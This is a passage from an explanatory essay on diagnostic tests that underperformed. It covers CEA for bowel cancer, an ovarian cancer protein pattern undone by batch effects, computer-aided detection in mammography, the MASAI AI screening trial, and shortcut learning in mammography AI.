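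How ill the patients were seems to have greatly affected the results. Another group of the time, led by Moore, tested 41 patients with colitis and got one positive result, from a patient who turned out to have cancer. Specificity among colitis patients without cancer was therefore 100%, compared with 23% in the second Cleveland series (6 of 26, counting both kinds of colitis). Most of Moore's patients came from an outpatient clinic, while those in Cleveland were extremely ill and needed surgery.

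Other laboratories also found CEA outside the bowel. In *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in Whole Serum*, MacSween, Warner and colleagues (1972) detected 85% of cancers confined to the colon, but also got positive results in patients with lung cancer, breast cancer and some non-malignant diseases. A 1971 study of 674 hospital patients had found raised CEA levels across a wide range of illnesses, according to *Tumor biomarkers for diagnosis, prognosis and targeted therapy*.

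Rule and Goleski-Reilly (1973), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) "fingerprints"*, judged the assay too insensitive to detect early cancers. *Preoperative serum levels of CEA and CA 242 in colorectal cancer* reports abnormal CEA in 32% of patients at Dukes stage B, where the tumour has grown through the bowel wall but not reached the lymph nodes. The figure was 38% at stage C, where the tumour has reached the lymph nodes, and 77% at stage D, where it has spread to distant organs. The test's measured sensitivity would therefore depend on the stages of the patients studied.

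Even 77% is well below the 97% reported in 1969, so advanced disease alone probably doesn't explain the original result. However, the assays differed too much for a close comparison.

A screening test would have to find cancers at an even earlier stage. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection of colorectal cancer* used stored blood that women had given in the years before their diagnosis. CEA rose as diagnosis approached in only 32.5% of those who developed bowel cancer. Women who had smoked were more likely to have a raised level, so the test partly detects smoking in apparently healthy people.

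### Ransohoff and Feinstein's analysis

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about diagnostic tests that disappoint after a promising start. Their two examples were CEA and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors had hoped would identify bacterial infections. They argued that better study design might have prevented both the optimism and the disillusionment.

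They argue, in part, that a test's apparent accuracy depends on the range, or spectrum, of people in the study. A negative result can rule out a disease only if the test is positive in nearly everyone who has it, including people with small, early tumours. If a study leaves those people out, the test looks better at ruling out the disease than it is. A positive result can confirm the disease only if the test is negative in people with conditions that resemble it. If the controls are mostly healthy, or have illnesses that nobody would confuse with the disease, the test looks better at confirming it than it is.

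The 1969 controls included patients with diseases of other organs as well as healthy volunteers. But a doctor who suspects bowel cancer mostly needs to distinguish it from other bowel diseases, and CEA did worst at that. Overfitting contributed little to the failure, because CEA is a single number that no program had selected from thousands of candidates. A larger study of the same kinds of patients would have produced much the same result, with a narrower confidence interval.

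Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned against letting the people who judge the test know the diagnosis, or the people who make the diagnosis know the test result. A technician who knows that a patient has cancer may repeat a puzzling assay if it is negative but accept it if it is positive. A physician who knows that a patient's CEA is high may order more examinations and find a small tumour that would have gone unnoticed in a patient with a low level. Either way, the test and the diagnosis agree more often than they should. LeBel and colleagues used a double-blind design, so this bias is unlikely to explain their results.

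The 1978 paper led to the name "spectrum bias", although Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use that exact term. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) uses "spectrum effect" instead, on the grounds that a test's accuracy naturally varies between groups of people. On this view, the 100% specificity among Moore's colitis patients and the 23% in Cleveland were both valid results, but it would be a mistake to quote either as the specificity of CEA in general.

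Studies of CEA have not fully solved this problem. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* pooled published results and found a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% for bowel cancer, but it rated 40% of its 151 studies as having a high risk of bias in patient selection. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still lists spectrum bias among its limitations, because some studies used healthy controls and others patients with benign bowel disease.

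The Association for Clinical Biochemistry (2012) advises against using CEA to screen for or diagnose bowel cancer. Doctors do use it to follow patients after treatment. *The Future of Tumor Markers* reports a recommendation to measure it every three to six months for five years after surgery, to catch a returning tumour. A doctor can then compare a patient's level with that patient's earlier ones, so it matters less that other people have raised levels for other reasons.

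### A protein pattern for ovarian cancer

Ovarian cancer is an obvious target for screening. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) noted in *The Lancet* that more than 80% of patients have advanced disease when doctors find it, and that only 35% of those survive for five years, compared with over 90% of stage I patients. The usual blood marker, CA125, is raised in only 50% to 60% of stage I patients. Petricoin's group, from the FDA and the National Cancer Institute, therefore looked for a pattern among many markers instead of a single marker.

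They obtained the pattern with a mass spectrometer, a machine that sorts molecules by mass. A technician puts a drop of serum on a chip whose coating binds some of its proteins. A laser then knocks these proteins loose and gives them an electric charge, and they fly towards a detector. Light ones arrive before heavy ones, so the time of flight gives the ratio of a protein's mass to its charge, written m/z. The machine produces a spectrum, a line showing how strong the signal was at each of 15,200 values of m/z.

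A computer program then searched the spectra of 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without. It started with hundreds of random sets of 5 to 20 m/z values and checked how well the signal strengths at each set's values separated the two groups. In imitation of natural selection, it kept the best sets, recombined their values into new sets and tested those, until one set separated all 100 women correctly. That set had five values (534, 989, 2111, 2251 and 2465), and nobody knew which proteins they belonged to.

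There are almost 7 billion billion ways to choose five values from 15,200, so a perfect separation of 100 women proves very little. Petricoin and colleagues therefore tested the pattern on 116 further samples without telling the operators the diagnoses. The program classified each sample as "cancer", "unaffected", or "new cluster" if it resembled neither group.

| Masked samples | Number | "Cancer" | "Unaffected" | "New cluster" |
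|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with ovarian cancer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women without it, from a clinic for those at high risk | 49 | 3 | 46 | 0 |
| Women with other illnesses, from the general population | 17 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The program detected all 50 cancers, 18 of them at stage I. Petricoin and colleagues also counted 63 of the 66 controls as correctly classified, a specificity of 95%. Those 63 included 16 "new cluster" samples, which the program classified as neither cancer nor healthy. It classified only 47 controls (71%) as unaffected.

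The program failed to classify 16 of the 17 women in the last row. All 17 had illnesses such as endometriosis, fibroids or sinusitis, and their blood came from an institute in New Jersey, while the other controls' blood came from a hospital in Chicago. Either the illnesses or the change of source could have altered the spectra, and either would be a reason to doubt that the program would work on women from outside the clinic.

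Even if every figure had held up, the test would not have been usable alone for general screening. Petricoin and colleagues put the frequency of ovarian cancer in the population likely to be screened at about 1 in 2,500. With perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, screening 2,500 women would find the one cancer and raise about 125 false alarms:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 2,499) ≈ 0.8%

The paper's abstract gives a positive predictive value of 94%, which is correct only for a group in which 43% of the women had cancer. Its discussion includes the caveat that general screening would need far fewer false positives. Even a positive predictive value of 10% in that setting would require a specificity of about 99.6%, which no study with 66 controls can establish.

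The paper nevertheless drew widespread media coverage, euphoria about a new era in cancer diagnosis, and a few thousand citations, according to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*. In its announcement, *Protein Patterns May Identify Ovarian Cancer*, the Institute said trials were under way.

### Signals from the machine

Petricoin's group also put their spectra online, where others could check them. Keith Baggerly, Jeffrey Morris and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, compared three sets of these spectra. The 2002 set came from the *Lancet* study. For the re-run set, Petricoin's group had tested the same women's serum on a different type of chip. For the new-patient set, they had tested other women's serum on that second type of chip.

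Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reported that the results generally did not carry over from one data set to another. They could not reproduce the results of two of the experiments after baseline correction, a routine step that subtracts the background signal from a spectrum. A protein peak should stand out above the background and remain after this step.

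In the new-patient set, both the Houston group and two other researchers, Sorace and Zhan, found that they could separate the cancers from the controls perfectly with just two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2. *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) explains that the lower value is suspicious because even a small molecule from the body's metabolism should weigh about as much as an amino acid, far more than 2.79. At that end of the spectrum, the machine mostly records noise. If noise can distinguish cancer patients from healthy women, the laboratory probably handled their samples differently, and that difference is likely to affect the rest of the spectrum too.

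Batch effects are differences caused by when or how a laboratory processes samples. They do little harm if each batch contains a mixture of patients and controls. But if a laboratory runs all its control samples on Monday and all its cancer samples on Tuesday, and the machine drifts slightly overnight, a program could separate the two groups perfectly even if all the blood came from the same person.

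Petricoin and colleagues argued in 2002 that noise could not end up in the final pattern, because the program would discard values that failed to separate the groups. This is true of noise that affects both groups alike, but a batch effect that coincides with the diagnosis does separate the groups, so the program would keep it. The masked test does not protect against this if the masked samples went through the same unequal handling. Petricoin's group also ran one woman's serum 100 times to show that the spectra were consistent, but those runs could not reveal whether cancer and control samples had been treated alike.

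The clearest batch effect was in a later study with a higher-resolution spectrometer. The group had run all the samples from healthy women before those from cancer patients, and the machine began to break down partway through. Baggerly and colleagues found a peak that was high in the healthy women and in about half of the cancer patients, because its level depended on the order of the runs rather than on who had cancer.

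There were also errors in the m/z scale. Most proteins in such a spectrum carry one charge, but some carry two and so appear at half the m/z. The tallest peak in the new-patient set was at 7966 and should have had a companion at 3983, but the companion was at 3993. Baggerly and colleagues concluded that the posted files used the software's default calibration, perhaps because of a mistake in exporting them. They estimated that values near the biggest peak were off by 2.5% in the new-patient set and 3.9% in the re-run set, although the machine was supposed to be accurate to a few tenths of a percent. The same protein would therefore appear at a different m/z in each set, so a pattern made of exact m/z values should not have transferred between them.

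In 2003 Wei Zhu and colleagues at Stony Brook chose 18 m/z values that separated cancers from controls in the re-run set, and reported that the same 18 also gave perfect separation in the new-patient set. Baggerly and colleagues got near-perfect separation in the new-patient set with 18 values chosen at random, because that set was so easy to divide. They also found that at 13 of Zhu's 18 values, the signal was stronger in cancer patients in one set and stronger in controls in the other, which should not happen with a protein released by tumours. *Signal in noise* (2005), from Baggerly's group in Houston, adds that Zhu's team had since reported that they did not perform the analysis as described.

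### The reply and the planned test

Petricoin and his colleague Lance Liotta did not accept that their data were biased. In a commentary subtitled "Producers and Consumers", their group said it was dangerous to read much into very low m/z values, and that the low end of the spectrum might contain biology not yet understood. They also said they had mixed cancers and controls at random on each chip, so the machine could not have treated them differently. Baggerly and colleagues (2007) answer the commentary point by point.

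The group's own description of its samples weakens the last point. By December 2004 its website described those in the new-patient set as "not randomized so that we could evaluate the effect of robotic automation". Baggerly and colleagues had also found that some samples in the 2002 set had clearly not been randomised, although the *Lancet* paper described cancers and controls as intermingled. The original group replied that they had planned the order of the runs in the high-resolution study and had never claimed to randomise them.

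MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies*, a 2005 news report, gives the original researchers' explanation of why the data sets disagreed. They had deliberately changed machines and methods between experiments, and would have been surprised if the spectra had stayed the same. This reasonably explains why the peaks moved, but not why cancer and control samples differed in the noise within a single set. It also implies that a laboratory would have to copy the original procedure very closely to use a published pattern. In *Reproducibility of SELDI/MALDI Spectra* (2004), Baggerly acknowledged that patterns of unidentified proteins are valid as long as the procedure stays stable.

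The critics showed that sample handling could explain the separation between cancer and control samples, but they did not rule out a useful pattern in the blood of women with ovarian cancer. Baggerly told MDedge that the method "may very well work", but that these data could not be used to show it.

Correlogic Systems, the Maryland company whose software had found the pattern, was preparing to sell a test called OvaCheck. Two large reference laboratories were helping to bring it to patients, according to Citeline's *Controversies in Proteomics*. *Lessons from controversy* (2005) records that the launch, planned for early 2004, was delayed amid doubts that the approach was reliable.

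Correlogic had hoped to offer OvaCheck as a laboratory service, which would not have required a full FDA review. In 2004 the FDA decided that the software was a medical device and needed review before sale. A year later the company was still negotiating. Its chief executive, Peter Levine, called the argument over the data "a purely academic debate", because OvaCheck used a different spectrometer and different signals from the 2002 study. Those differences also meant the 2002 results were not evidence for OvaCheck. Correlogic was testing the product on hundreds of samples but had released no results.

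Some later work on ovarian cancer took batch effects into account. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Multivariate Index Assay for Ovarian Cancer* measured a panel of known substances instead of unidentified peaks. The researchers analysed their samples twice, 86 days apart, with several reagent changes in between. The study could show that the measurements stayed consistent across batches, but not how the test would perform in screening, because the samples came from women already scheduled for surgery.

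## Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In 2005, while OvaCheck was still waiting for the FDA, CAD was already in everyday use in the United States. It had been on the market for seven years, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid for it. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, called it "an indispensable tool for breast imaging centers". In 2007, the most comprehensive study yet of CAD in routine screening reported poor results.

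### How the software marked a mammogram

Radiologists look for two main signs of breast cancer. Calcifications are tiny bright specks of calcium, and a tight cluster of them may indicate ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Masses are larger dense areas, and suspicious ones often have ragged edges with lines radiating outwards.

The first approved program, the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, worked with film. A laser scanned the mammogram and converted it to a digital signal, which a computer searched for suspicious areas, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*. Programs of this generation generally searched in stages. To find calcifications, they subtracted the smooth background so that small bright specks stood out, then grouped specks that were close together. To find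 masses, they looked for dense patches and for lines that pointed to a common centre.

This search picked up many harmless spots. For each spot, the program then measured features that engineers had chosen by hand, such as the number of specks in a cluster or the raggedness of an edge. A classifier tuned on mammograms with known diagnoses combined these measurements into a score. If the score was above a threshold, the program marked the spot on a small picture of the mammogram.

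The FDA approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, six months after receiving the application. Under the terms in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, radiologists were to finish an ordinary reading before looking at the software's marks, to catch anything they had overlooked. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the software does not mark every suspicious area, so radiologists also must not drop a finding of their own just because it is unmarked.

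A radiologist who follows these instructions can add recalls but not withdraw them, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. The software's value depends on how many extra cancers radiologists find for each extra false alarm.

### Approval and payment

The favourable early evidence came largely from selected mammograms. Researchers went back to earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer, which radiologists had passed as normal, and counted how often the software marked the place where the tumour later appeared. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study of this kind from 2000, in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced the misses by 77%, to about 5%. RSNA's 2004 press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* reported that the software had marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed. The improvement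 quoted when the ImageChecker was approved was more modest, with radiologists expected to find almost 88 of every 100 cancers instead of about 80.

Those percentages for missed cancers are based on the assumption that a radiologist would have acted on every correct mark. Nobody had to distinguish the correct marks from the false ones, and the percentages do not include healthy women who might be sent for further tests because of false marks.

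Reader studies come closer to practice because radiologists read the mammograms with and without the marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found between screens. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%. All 19 radiologists also recalled more women, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

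In that enriched set, the radiologists made about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer they found. If the same changes in rates occurred among 1,000 women in a screening programme, five of them with cancer, radiologists would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women, or 140 false recalls per extra cancer. This estimate is rough because the 31 cancers were unusually hard to see.

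The best early evidence from a working clinic came from Timothy Freer and his colleague Ulissey in Plano, Texas, who used CAD for a year on 12,860 women. For each woman, the radiologist recorded an opinion before and after seeing CAD's marks. The number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, although AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported that Freer told a conference CAD had not unduly raised recall rates. The increase meant roughly 150 more women were recalled, or 19 for each extra cancer.

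Nineteen recalls for each cancer found would be a good ratio by American standards. But a radiologist who knows that the software will mark the mammogram may search it less carefully the first time. Some of the gain may also have come simply from looking twice, as may have happened in PAPNET's rechecking studies.

False marks were a concern from the start. About three months after approval, R2 asked the FDA to approve new software that "significantly reduces extraneous marks", according to beudamed's *P970058 S002*, a copy of the agency's record. The FDA approved the software in January 1999 and, a month later, approved a plan to study the device after its release (beudamed's *P970058 S003*).

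The software was already approved, but it became widely used only after Medicare increased its payment for it in 2002. Radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 the share was 74% among Medicare patients. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also links the rapid adoption to approval and payment, and *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems* lists higher profits for breast imaging among the reasons for using CAD. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, for a national total of over $400 million a year.

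### Three studies of routine use

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the 2007 study, which AuntMinnie covered in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. It included 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker during those years, so the team could compare their results before and after adoption. The team used registries to identify cancers diagnosed within a year of each mammogram.

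Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, repeated the study on a larger scale, with more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states. Of these facilities, 25 used CAD. In 2015 a group led by Constance Lehman studied digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without.

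| Study | Use of CAD | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, seven facilities | Before | 80.4% | 90.2% | 10.1% |
| | After | 84.0% | 87.2% | 13.2% |
| 2011, facilities that adopted CAD | Before | unchanged | 91.9% | 8.4% |
| | After | unchanged | 91.4% | 8.9% |
| 2015, digital mammograms | Without | 87.3% | 91.4% | 9.1% |
| | With | 85.3% | 91.6% | 8.7% |

In the 2007 study, biopsies at the seven facilities rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women had cancer in the period after the facilities began using the software. Treating the observed changes as real, Fenton's team calculated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

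These changes are what one would expect if the radiologists had simply become more willing to recall women. In the usual textbook model, a reader's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy women and one for women with cancer. If readers in this model start at 80.4% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity, then lower their threshold until specificity falls to 87.2%, their sensitivity rises to about 84%, the same as at the seven facilities with the software.

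The study's AUC was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, which would mean that radiologists using CAD were less able to tell cancer from healthy tissue, whatever their threshold. However, this estimate draws on all 43 facilities, whose patients and radiologists differed in ways that the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for, so the before-and-after comparison is probably more reliable.

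DCIS also rose from 28.1% of the cancers found before CAD to 37.4% afterwards, presumably because the software was good at marking calcifications. Finding more DCIS may prevent some invasive cancers, but many cases grow slowly or never cause harm.

NEJM Clinician reports that recalls rose by half a percentage point with CAD in the 2011 study, compared with three points in the 2007 study. The later study included 1,013 cancers in women screened with CAD and covered a longer period of use, so the earlier figure may partly reflect unfamiliar software or an unrepresentative set of seven facilities. Sensitivity still did not improve in the later study. MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy* quotes the team's concern that CAD "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality".

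Lehman's group found no extra recalls with CAD, but no benefit either. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with CAD and without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. In a commentary on the results, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for it.

### The defenders' objections and CADET II

Ferris Hall, who wrote the editorial on the 2007 study, called the results surprising and disappointing but did not think they would necessarily end the use of CAD, according to MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still expected CAD to become increasingly important, provided designers dealt with some neglected problems. Others objected that the 2007 study had covered one product in its early years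 at only seven facilities. The two larger studies largely answered that objection.

A subtler objection is that sensitivity can understate how many more cancers radiologists find with CAD. Fenton's and Lehman's teams counted a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed within about a year of the mammogram. Suppose that 100 cancers are diagnosed in that time, and radiologists find 80 of them by screening. CAD then helps them find ten more, all so small that they would otherwise have been diagnosed years later. The radiologists have now found 90 of 110 cancers, so sensitivity has risen only from 80% to 82%, although screening has found an eighth more cancers.

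The number of cancers found can also be a misleading measure of benefit. Diagnostic Imaging reported that some long-time users of computer-aided detection saw detection surge and then return to its old level in stable screening populations. This makes sense because a better detector finds a backlog of small tumours in its first round, and after that radiologists can find cancers only as fast as new ones develop. The benefit would then be finding tumours when they are smaller.

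Neither objection is a sound defence of CAD, because any such benefit should have appeared in other measures. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the 2011 study found no improvement in the stage or size of invasive tumours, or in how often they had reached the lymph nodes. Earlier detection should also have reduced the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Lehman's group found a higher rate of these with CAD (0.76 per 1,000 examinations) than without it (0.62), though the difference could be due to chance.

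All three American studies were observational, though, and facilities might have used CAD on the more difficult mammograms. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and the largest one of this generation of software had much better results for CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports this trial, CADET II, in which 31,057 women had film mammograms at three English centres. In England two people normally read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether one reader using CAD could replace them. Most of the women had their mammograms read both ways.

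| CADET II | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers and recalled five more women per 1,000. Since two readers generally find more small cancers than one, this suggests that CAD helped. But no group had a single reader without CAD, so the trial did not measure how much it helped. The American studies compared readers with and without CAD, although less rigorously, and found no benefit. Both results can be right, because the studies made different comparisons in different screening programmes. Before CAD, the English readers already recalled only about a third as many women as the American ones, and they may have been more selective about which CAD marks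 they followed.

### The marks and the people reading them

The software marked most cancers. In Plano it marked 40 of the 49, while the radiologist found 41 before looking at the marks. But it also marked many areas that were not cancer, and radiologists there dismissed 97.4% of its marks. In the study with 19 readers, the software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case, and 82% of the cases without cancer had at least one. The presence of a mark was therefore almost no help in telling whether a woman had cancer.

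CAD makes two to four marks per woman, so a radiologist who screens 1,000 women has to consider 2,000 to 4,000 marks. Even if CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, only one of these marks would point to a cancer the radiologist would otherwise miss. The radiologist has to follow up that mark and dismiss nearly all the rest.

Radiologists rarely changed their decisions in response to CAD marks when they reread digital mammograms from DMIST, a large American screening trial, with two commercial CAD programs. Their average AUC was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with either program.

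Radiologists can also trust the software too much and take the absence of a mark as reassurance. In a reader study led by Stephen Taplin, radiologists were less likely to call a visible mass abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Lehman's group found a hint of the same effect in practice. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. CAD should not lower sensitivity if radiologists finish their own reading first and keep to it. The group advised caution about this subgroup result, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

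Radiologists also behave differently in a study than in a clinic, a difference known as the laboratory effect. They know that the set contains many cancers and that their decisions won't lead to needless biopsies. In the study with 19 readers, a quarter of the cases had cancer, and the readers recalled 16.9% of the healthy women even without CAD, whereas the British trial's double readers recalled 3.4% of all women. A radiologist who expects one case in four to be cancer has more reason to take a CAD mark seriously than one who expects five in 1,000. The DMIST study also took place outside the clinic but found no benefit, so the laboratory effect cannot explain every difference between early and later results.

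Both the software and the way people used it contributed to the failure, but it is hard to put most of the blame on radiologists when so few of the marks were useful. The approval studies measured how many cancers the software could mark, and it did mark many in practice. They measured much less well whether a radiologist could pick out the right marks from thousands of wrong ones.

### Deep learning and the MASAI trial

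Newer mammography programs are neural networks. The strongest evidence for them comes from the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Like the older programs, the software marked suspicious findings, but its score also directed the second radiologist's time to the women most likely to have cancer.

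An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that screening with AI was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the whole trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer readings to do.

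*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

| MASAI | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
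| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The investigators had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher), so the method passed, but the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless said that it "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

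There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, without a formal statistical test. The differences are encouraging, but the counts are small.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should be interpreted as cautiously as the American figures. If AI had found the same extra cancers at screening without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, since 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 0.78. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers.

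Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel took it as a good sign that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more worrying than DCIS, although slow-growing tumours are often small too. If AI finds cancers earlier, women screened with it should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

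Even with these doubts, MASAI is much better evidence than anything available for CAD in 1998. The trial assigned women to AI at random, so the radiologists could not have saved it for difficult cases. The readings determined the women's care, and the investigators waited to see which cancers had been missed. In January 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Other ways of using AI have also done well in studies without randomisation. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the software acted as a third reader and the two radiologists did not see its results, so its marks could not distract or reassure them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readings worked better than the usual two.

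### From Sweden to a single American reader

European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). In the United States, one radiologist usually reads it alone. The MASAI trial saved work by dropping the second reading for most women, which would save nothing at an American clinic that already uses one reader. Such a clinic would have to hire another radiologist to give its high-risk women a second reading.

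The nearest American equivalent would be a comparison between one radiologist who looks at the software's marks and scores and one who does not. Neither MASAI nor CADET II made this comparison, and MASAI also did not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of giving high-risk women two readers. CADET II had a good result for one reader with CAD that was not repeated in American clinics, though its software was far cruder than MASAI's.

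Swedish radiologists also recall about 2% of women, while American radiologists recall about 10%. A program that helps Swedish radiologists find a few more cancers might affect American radiologists differently. It might lead them to raise even more false alarms, or it might help them dismiss some. Newer software is more accurate, so a benefit is plausible, but measuring it would take a trial with American radiologists.

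MASAI also tested only one version of the software. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, the older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share did not improve for interval cancers (45.0% and 44.5%). Updating the software alone can therefore change which women get a second reading.

### Adding mammograms from elsewhere

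Developers often train a program on mammograms from more places so that it will work in more places. This can backfire, as Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues found in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (July 2026). They started with 5,997 examinations from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, of which 149 had suspicious findings (2.5%, although the paper gives 1.29%). They kept a network already trained on mammograms unchanged and trained only a final layer to separate suspicious examinations from normal ones.

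They then added abnormal cases from two public collections, one of scanned American films and the other of digital mammograms from China. The normal cases and the test set still came only from Newfoundland.

| Training data | AUC on Newfoundland test cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With Chinese abnormal cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With American abnormal cases | 0.640 | 55% |
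| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

The team had prepared all the images the same way, adjusting brightness and cropping to the breast. To test whether the images still showed where they came from, they trained the final layer to identify each image's collection. It was right at least 98.8% of the time for each collection. The preparation had not removed the differences between scanners, films and image processing.

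In the mixed training data, every image from outside Newfoundland was abnormal, so a program could do well by learning to recognise images from elsewhere. This shortcut would be useless on the Newfoundland test set, because all the images come from the same place. The ovarian cancer spectra had a similar flaw when a laboratory ran healthy women's samples before those of cancer patients.

One of the team's own results does not fit this explanation well, so the cause of the drop in performance remains uncertain. The team tested the mixed programs on sets that combined normal cases from Newfoundland with abnormal cases from both Newfoundland and abroad. A program that relied on origin should have done extremely well on these sets, because every foreign case was abnormal, but the AUC was only about 0.65.

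The drop was also measured on few cases, because the test set held only a fifth of the Newfoundland patients, or about 30 suspicious examinations. The analysis treated the several images from each examination as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The program was also not typical of commercial products. Its best AUC was 0.737, while Transpara reached 0.928 in the Norwegian study, although on the different task of finding cancers. The experiment is still a good reason to test on the local screening population before and after adding data from elsewhere, because the extra cases made this program worse at its intended task.

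## Pneumonia detectors for chest radiographs

The Newfoundland experiment did not settle whether the program had learned to recognise where its mammograms came from. Eight years earlier, researchers had asked the same question about pneumonia detectors and got a clearer answer.

Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs. On a chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, it can appear as a patchy white area, but so can several other conditions. Doctors therefore also consider symptoms such as fever and cough before diagnosing it.

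### CheXNet and the four radiologists

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, then the largest public collection of chest X-rays, with software-generated labels for 14 conditions. A group at Stanford University used 98,637 of the images to train CheXNet, a 121-layer neural network. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) claimed in *CheXNet* that the network detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Two days later a Stanford news article by Kubota (2017), *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, publicized the claim.

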